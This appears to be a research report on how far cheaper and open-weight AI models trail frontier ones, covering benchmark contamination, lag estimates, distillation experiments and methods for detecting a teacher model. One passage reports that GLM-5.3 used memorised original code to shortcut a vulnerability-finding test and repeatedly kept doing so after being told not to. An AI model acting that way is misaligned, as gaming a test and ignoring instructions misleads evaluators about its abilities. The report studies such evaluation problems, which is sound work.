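CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which gives about 14 instead. The two descriptions differ only by rounding. Each model's score also has a margin of error of 28 points, so anything from 10 to 16 is plausible.

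With odds of success 12.5 times higher than V4 Pro's, GPT-5.5 would have a 58% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and a 99% chance on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a 48-point gap on hard tasks and a 9-point gap on easy ones. Part of the near-parity on public tests arises because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, whether or not anyone trained on the questions. The mathematics tests, on which all four models scored 90% or more, can hardly separate them.

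On every benchmark in the table except OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5's odds are less than six times V4 Pro's, well short of 12.5. On OTIS-AIME 2025 it scored 100%, which makes its odds infinite. On PortBench the ratio is about 4.5. The ratios are below 12.5 partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 95% of one half of a test and 5% of the other, or 50% overall. Multiplying its odds on every task by 12.5 would raise these scores to 99.6% and 40%, or 70% overall, which multiplies the overall odds by only 2.3.

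A single ability number also can't show that a model is strong at mathematics and weak at long programming jobs. It averages across domains, so the result depends on which domains are included. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If only the nine benchmarks in the table are counted, the three with the widest gaps carry half the weight. GPT-5.5's average lead is 20 percentage points over all five domains, but about 9 without cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. Neither choice is wrong, but the total is of little use to a buyer who wants a model for science questions. CAISI's own choice of domains has also changed, since its July results for GLM-5.2 include no abstract reasoning test.

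### Why a gap on private tests doesn't prove contamination

V4 Pro could have done worse on the held-out tests because contamination had inflated its public scores, or because DeepSeek had trained it mainly for other kinds of tasks. PortBench is held out, but it also tests a different kind of work from GPQA-Diamond. A developer that concentrated on mathematics and science questions would get much the same pattern of scores even if its training data contained no test questions.

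The largest gap in the table, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where models have to break into deliberately vulnerable programs. CAISI built the test from 285 public challenges and estimated V4 Pro's score, 32%, from part of it. If DeepSeek trained on those challenges, that should have raised the score. The low score therefore suggests that V4 Pro is weaker than GPT-5.5 at this kind of work, unless GPT-5.5 trained on the challenges.

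OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. The gap between the two scores therefore isn't proof that DeepSeek trained on the test, unless OpenAI did too. A more ordinary explanation for both models is that cheaper models keep up on short, well-defined problems but fall behind on long ones. DeepSeek reported the same weakness in its smaller Flash model.

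Frontier models can also improve on a public test without improving on a private one. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, scores in CAISI's tests rose from 79% to 87% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 60% to 61% on PortBench. PortBench's margin of error is about 4 points, so the test may have missed a modest improvement.

CAISI found a similar split in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, level with Opus 4.8, but only 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. Z.ai's claim therefore looks too generous for this kind of programming, though the scores don't show why GLM-5.2 does worse at it.

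Separating the explanations would require a private test that matched a public one in style and difficulty, as GSM1k matched GSM8K. A drop in score between the two would then be hard to attribute to training priorities. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified are not matched in this way, because PortBench involves rewriting whole programs and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing bugs. Private test scores also don't show where an ability came from. V4 Pro can port some programs that it was unlikely to have trained on, but it could have learned to do so from DeepSeek's own training or from a teacher model.

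### Private tasks with familiar contents

A new task can still be built on material that a model has already seen. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted new vulnerabilities in open-source code and had GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, look for them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reconstructed some of the original code from memory and used it to reach the result, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to support a finding it had already made.

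Nobody could have trained on the planted flaws, but a model that has memorized the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the weights. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this problem doesn't necessarily raise the cheaper models' scores relative to theirs. PortBench could have a milder version of the problem if some of its programs are well known.

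Cheaper models can do as well as or better than expensive ones on new tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* covers a November 2026 comparison by the Israeli security firm A Security, which generated web applications with planted vulnerabilities for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and four other closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did no better. V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, while the closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85.

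This is good evidence against the idea that cheap models only do well on leaked questions, but weaker evidence that they match the frontier. Each lab had 14 vulnerabilities, so scores of 93% and 86% differ by only one vulnerability. The models also worked inside A Security's own system of four agents and started from a list of 100 leads, which removes much of the planning a long attack requires. The comparison included no Claude model. The costs covered only those four agents, and a complete scan would cost more.

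### What the cheaper model costs for the same work

CAISI also tested whether V4 Pro is cheap for what it can do. It looked for a US model that was neither much more expensive per token nor much worse on public benchmarks, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. The two scored close together on CAISI's ability scale, with 749 points for mini and 800 for V4 Pro, and their margins of error overlap.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI's cost method can't yet handle partial scores, so it left out PortBench. It also left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

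| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input (text already processed) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, which model costs less depends on the job. Reading a new 100,000-token document and writing a 1,000-token answer would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that rereads 5 million cached tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and writes 50,000 would cost about 59 cents with V4 Pro and 75 cents with mini. The two models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so CAISI measured the total cost of each task.

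The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. This avoids rewarding a model for stopping early, but it leaves out the money a buyer spends on failed attempts and favours easier tasks.

The saving looks far larger against a big closed model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, a flagship model from last year that had similar ability on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost per task as $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much, based on advertised prices and on tasks that both models always solved. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer, who can choose the cheapest adequate model from any company.

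### How many months behind?

Testers often express a gap in ability as a time lag. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the cheaper one and count the months between the two releases. Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing cheap models with expensive ones. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, is both cheap and closed.

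In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models released since January had been four months behind on average, half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. Epoch averaged over several leading models, while CAISI assessed one, and Epoch used its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are much less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

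AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. The first gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second kind simulated an attack on a corporate network. In one of these simulations, The Last Ones, the network has about 20 machines and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier itself.

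AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

Several testers measured GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives one estimate by applying the lag calculation to the Artificial Analysis index.

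| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, separate cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

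On cybersecurity, the American and British testers used different sets of tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same other model. Their agreement gives some support to CAISI's methods, though it doesn't validate PortBench. The lag is longest on the longest tasks, which fits the pattern in V4 Pro's scores.

A lag in months also shows little about how far ahead the newest closed models are, because it gives the age of the ones a cheaper model has caught up with. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, level with a model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model had already reached 60. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Yet within about two weeks of that, Raschka estimated K3.1 Pro's lag at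 only three months. AISI likewise warns that its estimate of four to seven months can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Newer estimates still depend on the test. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a calculation by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed by 3%. The calculation used one benchmark, LiveBench, on which V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Eleven days later, Epoch published a cybersecurity version of its index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a September test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight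 models were about seven months behind. Developers are unlikely to have trained their models for furniture assembly, so this lag suggests that the cheaper models' weakness extends beyond programming and hacking.

The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware's article is a forecast of what might happen if closed laboratories block distillation and chips stay scarce, so it doesn't belong with the measured lags.

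Measurements differ on how large the lag is, but rarely on which models are behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year. Many buyers care less about the lag than about whether a model is good enough for their work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Models can become good enough for such work while remaining six months behind the frontier.

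## Experiments on what a student model learns from a teacher

Unlike a held-out test, a training experiment can show where an ability came from, because researchers choose the student, the teacher and the data. They can also test how far the ability extends beyond the training examples. A well-known 2023 experiment made distillation look unpromising. By 2025 the results were much better, mainly because teacher models had begun to write out their reasoning.

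### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several teams fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models performed nearly as well. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitation models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data came from about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

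About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, even when they were trained on more conversations.

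The crowd workers were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, while an imitator trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was entirely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

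A student model picks up its teacher's style easily because almost every training example demonstrates it. A confident tone or a tidy list looks much the same whether the subject is baseball or chemistry. Facts are harder to pick up because learning who won one World Series doesn't help a model name the winner of another. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that imitation data a thousandth the size of the pre-training data can't make up for a weaker base model. They also warn that training a student to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

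Imitation worked better when the training data resembled the test. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and trained separate student models on them.

| Training data | Score of 7B student | Score of 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
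| 6,000 questions like the benchmark's | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger base model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches, which favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words. The same rule may have lowered the broad imitators' scores because they replied in ChatGPT's chatty paragraphs. If so, they lost less knowledge than the table suggests.

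### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning traces include false starts and corrections as well as the steps that worked. A student trained on them can learn a method that applies to many problems, so learning from traces is more like learning a style than learning facts.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known test of this. DeepSeek fine-tuned its six R1-Distill models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives results for five of the six, along with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write reasoning traces. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

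| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

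The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics test, but only about half as high in coding and well below it in science. A reader who looked only at the AIME scores would greatly overestimate the student's overall ability.

These results also show that a student's capacity limits what it can learn. All the students trained on the same samples, yet the 1.5B model reached 36% of R1's AIME score and the 32B model reached 91%. Most of that improvement came between 1.5B and 14B parameters. Other properties of the base model also matter, since the 70B Llama student did slightly worse in mathematics than a Qwen student less than half its size.

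In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a strong base model needs far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded any question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

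Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, one more problem out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. So the choice of examples mattered more than the number, although with only 30 problems all these differences are uncertain.

Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. The student can't have gained much knowledge from 1,000 examples when nearly half were wrong. The researchers suggest that Qwen had already learned to reason from its pre-training text, and that the fine-tuning only activated the ability. If so, Qwen's reasoning ability was only partly inherited, because Gemini's solutions prompted it to reason at length but most of the skill came from Alibaba's pre-training.

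The researchers raised the student's AIME score further, to 56.7%, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it think for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scores also rise with thinking time in models that had not been distilled, and traced this mainly to the low scores that models get when testers cut their thinking short. The student therefore did not necessarily get this pattern from Gemini.

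The *s1* results include two other students of about the same size, which makes it possible to compare teachers.

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Teacher's AIME 2024 score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| s1, without added thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 79.8% | 63.3% |
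| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 800,000 | 79.8% | 72.6% |

With 17,000 examples each, the student of the stronger teacher scored 20 points higher. With R1 as the teacher, using 47 times as many examples added about 9 points. These comparisons are rough because different teams trained the models in different ways. Every student scored below its teacher, but this doesn't limit a finished product, because a developer can continue training the student with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected that doing so would improve its own students substantially.

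### How much the traces themselves matter

The 2025 students also had better base models than the 2023 ones, so the traces may not explain all of the improvement. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by fine-tuning the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on answers to mathematics problems from the same teacher, Qwen3-32B. One student was trained on answers that the teacher wrote in its thinking mode, with full reasoning traces, and the other on answers from its ordinary mode. They kept only answers that reached the correct result.

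Training on a strong model's correct answers improved the student very little without the long reasoning traces that led to them. The base model scored 13.0% on AIME 2024, the student trained without the traces scored 16.0%, and the student trained with them scored 52.0%. On AIME 2025, the three scores were 9.3%, 13.0% and 37.0%.

A provider that shows customers only final answers, or a short summary of the reasoning, therefore withholds the material most useful for copying its model. This doesn't prevent distillation altogether, since a developer can still ask the model to explain its steps in the visible answer. The experiment didn't test how well such explanations replace real traces.

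### Inheriting an ability against developing it

DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32B Qwen base model. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. That copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the copy trained on R1's samples scored 72.6%. The distilled copy also scored 7 points higher on GPQA-Diamond and 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

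For a developer with a model of this size, inheriting the ability was cheaper than developing it and worked better. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Before a small model could inherit the ability, DeepSeek had to develop it in a larger one, using reinforcement learning to raise a 671-billion-parameter base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also concludes that distillation is economical, but that progress past the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

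A smaller experiment is a fairer comparison, because the teacher was the same size as the student. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 7,500 problems. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's correct solutions, using at most eight per problem. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the original model's correct solutions.

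| Model | Training problems | 500 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Original, after reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Original, fine-tuned on the improved model's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| Original, fine-tuned on its own solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |

The third model inherited almost the whole gain, including on problems outside the training set. The control improved by nearly 11 points on the problems it had practised but by less than 1 point on the test. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the third model must have learned something useful from the improved model's solutions.

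Nobody could tell from the test scores which model had developed the ability and which had inherited it. However, the conditions were close to ideal. The teacher and student began as the same model, and the test was much like the training problems, neither of which is true when a company distills a rival's model.

### Solving new problems or solving the same ones more often

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve problems that used to defeat it, or because it now gets right every time what it used to get right occasionally. Researchers separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

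$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

for that problem, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts for almost nothing at $k = 1$, but at $k = 256$ the chance of at least one success is 92%.

The ranking of two models can therefore depend on $k$. Suppose model A solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 2% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A scores 45% and B scores 2%. With 256 attempts, A scores 50% and B scores 99%.

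In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in practice. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also eventually solve nearly every AIME problem that their trained versions could.

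Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one valid solution per problem. They also saw the reversal in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

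Kim and colleagues explain how reinforcement learning can make a model worse at the hardest problems. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the problem affects training only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the model solves a problem once in 256 tries, all eight attempts will fail about 97% of the time. Easier problems then determine how the weights change, and the model can lose the rare solution. In their experiment, the trained model failed every attempt at about a sixth of the problems that the original model had solved 1 to 4 times in 256 attempts.

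Distillation did better on this measure. Yue and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base model, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and the student stayed well ahead at every number of attempts they plotted. They conclude that R1 taught it new ways of reasoning. This runs against the common suspicion that an ability a model develops itself must go deeper than one it copies. However, the evidence comes from a single student, and the results would look the same if R1's 800,000 samples included problems much like those in the test.

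Kim and colleagues accept the finding but attribute it to new knowledge. They trained their own student on a teacher's solutions, using only problems that the base model could already solve at least occasionally. The student became more accurate, but it couldn't solve a wider range of problems and got worse at the hardest ones, much as models do after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model did solve a wider range, and they infer that its training data contained knowledge the base model lacked. The two students also differed in other ways, including the variety of their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. It does fit the 2023 results, which indicate that a few examples can teach a model to use what it already knows but that teaching it new knowledge takes examples with broad coverage.

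The finding that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model is less settled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that it can when training presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and practice on tasks with many steps might have this effect too. K3.1 Pro's extra post-training may be an example, but only a pass@k test of both models could show whether K3 would have solved the same tasks given hundreds of attempts.

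The difference matters less to most buyers than to researchers. A company that wants one correct answer gains a great deal from a model that succeeds 80% of the time instead of 5%, even if both models can eventually solve the problem. The exception is work that a program can check, such as code with good tests, where running a cheap model many times may be practical.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

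Most of these tests involve mathematics, because the answers are easy to check. Huan and colleagues tested how training on mathematics affects a model's other abilities. Besides the students that learned from Qwen3-32B, they trained another copy of the same base model on the same problems by reinforcement learning, using only the correct answers as a guide. The table compares this copy with the student that learned from full reasoning traces.

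| Test | Base model | Distilled student | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

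The two methods performed similarly in mathematics. The distilled student also improved in science and planning, which its training data didn't cover. Anthropic has reported from unpublished work that distilled reasoning similarly raised ability in untargeted domains. But the distilled student got worse at coding, and much worse at following instructions and answering everyday questions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, although the gain in following instructions was negligible.

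Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment provides better evidence.

Some of the losses may reflect the format of the student's answers rather than lost ability. A CoQA score of 1.7% is so low that the student probably didn't answer in the expected form, perhaps because it reasoned at length when the test required a few words. That still matters to someone who needs short answers, but it should be much easier to fix than missing knowledge.

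The researchers' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning pulls a model further from its starting point because the student has to reproduce text that another model wrote, while reinforcement learning works with text the model already tends to produce. Their measurements support this only in part. The distilled student's token probabilities changed more than those of the model trained by reinforcement learning. But by one measure, the two models' internal activity on non-reasoning tasks shifted by almost the same amount (38.2 and 36.9), even though their scores on those tasks were far apart.

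Narrow training data probably explains much of the damage. The distilled student was trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples covered far more than mathematics, and its distilled 32B model scored 17 points higher in coding than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore does not inevitably reduce coding ability. A cheaper model could still match its teacher on subjects the developer collected data for and fall behind its own base model elsewhere.

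On-policy distillation might avoid the problem, since the student trains on its own text. But the Qwen team's result for that method came from a mathematics competition, so it doesn't show whether the student kept its other abilities.

These experiments also used short problems. ACPBench asks questions about plans, but no student had to carry out a job lasting hours, the kind of work on which cheaper models were furthest behind in the held-out tests. A small difference in reliability per step can explain a large gap on such work. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a teacher that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, while a student that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so the true effect depends on how well the student recovers.

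## Tests that look for a teacher in the finished model

Researchers who run a training experiment know what the student model learned from, but often only the developer knows this about a released model. A developer that copied a rival has little reason to say so. Several research groups have therefore looked for traces of a teacher in the finished model.

### A model that gives another model's name

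People often suspect distillation when a new model, asked what it is, answers that it is Claude or ChatGPT. A model tends to give whichever name most often followed that question in its training text. The name could come from a rival's outputs, if the developer trained on them without removing the lines where the rival model identifies itself. It could also come, without any distillation, from the web text used to train base models, because people have posted chatbot conversations online for years, including the ones used in the 2023 imitation experiments.

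A correct answer is equally weak evidence that a model was not distilled from a rival. Developers train their models to give their own names in post-training, so a distilled model can still give the right one.

Habits of phrasing are slightly more informative. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted such habits in 200 answers that each of several models gave to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. But a student model could pick up these habits from many sources.

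Comparing behaviour more broadly doesn't solve the problem. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version.

### Comparing a suspect with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues avoid much of this problem by examining how a model changed between two versions. The tester needs the suspect model, an earlier checkpoint from the same line (ideally from before any distillation), and a list of candidate teachers.

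The tester first puts a few hundred public questions to each candidate and saves the answers. The suspect then reads each answer, and the tester records how well it predicted the text. The measure is the next-token loss, averaged over the tokens, so a lower number means a better prediction. The earlier checkpoint reads the same answers. For a question $x$ and a candidate's answer $y$, the score is

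$$f = -\big(\ell_S(x,y) - \ell_R(x,y)\big) = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss and $\ell_R$ is the earlier checkpoint's. A high score means that the suspect has become much better at predicting this candidate's text. The tester averages the scores over all the questions and names the candidate with the highest average. (A second version of the rule sorts each candidate's scores and counts how often each candidate wins at the same rank.)

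Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| Candidate teacher | Loss of earlier checkpoint | Loss of suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The suspect predicts A's text best, but so did the earlier checkpoint, probably because A's prose is simple and predictable. The suspect improved most on B's text. Its score of 0.28 there means that it assigns B's tokens about 1.3 times the probability that the earlier checkpoint did, on a geometric average.

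To test the method on models with a known history, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers, using about 1,000 answers at a time. They kept the 19 students that improved on their base models and added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of them. The method correctly identified the teacher of all 19. When they used only the suspect's loss, without the earlier checkpoint, they never identified two of the three teachers.

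Rawat and colleagues also tested the method on seven public models that other teams had distilled from R1: DeepSeek's six R1-Distill models and s1.1-32B, a later version of *s1* that learned from R1 instead of Gemini. It identified R1 as the teacher every time, from ten candidates that included Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The method doesn't require the original prompts, since the researchers didn't know which ones DeepSeek had used. It was less robust to unusual instructions. When the researchers had Llama answer in a specialised format, the basic method identified Llama as the teacher of only two of the four students.

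### What happens when the teacher hides its reasoning

The result depended on R1 showing its full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, it did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. The final answers contain only about 6% as many words as R1's full outputs, and the students had learned mostly from the reasoning that was left out. Guessing among the ten candidates would have been right 10% of the time. The method may have done worse than guessing because other candidates' visible reasoning looked more like the students' training data than R1's final answers did.

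The method can identify a teacher that writes no reasoning traces. In the controlled tests, it recognised all seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write them. It has difficulty when the student learned from reasoning that the tester can't see. Many closed models show customers only a summary of their reasoning, so the method is least reliable for the teachers named in most accusations. If a developer got around the summaries and trained on the full reasoning, an outsider with only the summaries might fail to identify the teacher.

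### From naming a teacher to deciding whether there was one

The results so far depend on the true teacher being on the list of candidates. In a real investigation, it may not be, or the model being tested may not have had a teacher. The method always ranks some candidate first, so the tester has to decide how large a lead counts as evidence.

Rawat and colleagues' detector reports distillation if the margin between the top two average scores exceeds a threshold. In the example above, the margin is 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. They tested the detector on cases with the true teacher on the list and an equal number with the teacher removed, so random answers would be right 50% of the time.

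| Models tested | How the researchers set the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 controlled students | On the same students | 85.5% |
| 19 controlled students | On other students, including some with the same teacher | 82.9% |
| 19 controlled students | On students of other teachers only | 60.5% |
| 7 public models | On the controlled students | 53.6% |
| 7 public models | On the other six public models | 92.9% |

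The detector worked well when the researchers had already measured other students of the same teacher. Without such examples, it did little better than chance on the public models. The margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student, so a threshold that suits one teacher can be badly wrong for another. On one of its two question sets, s1.1-32B had a margin of 0.105, which is above the 0.067 threshold from the controlled students but below the 0.176 threshold from the other R1 students.

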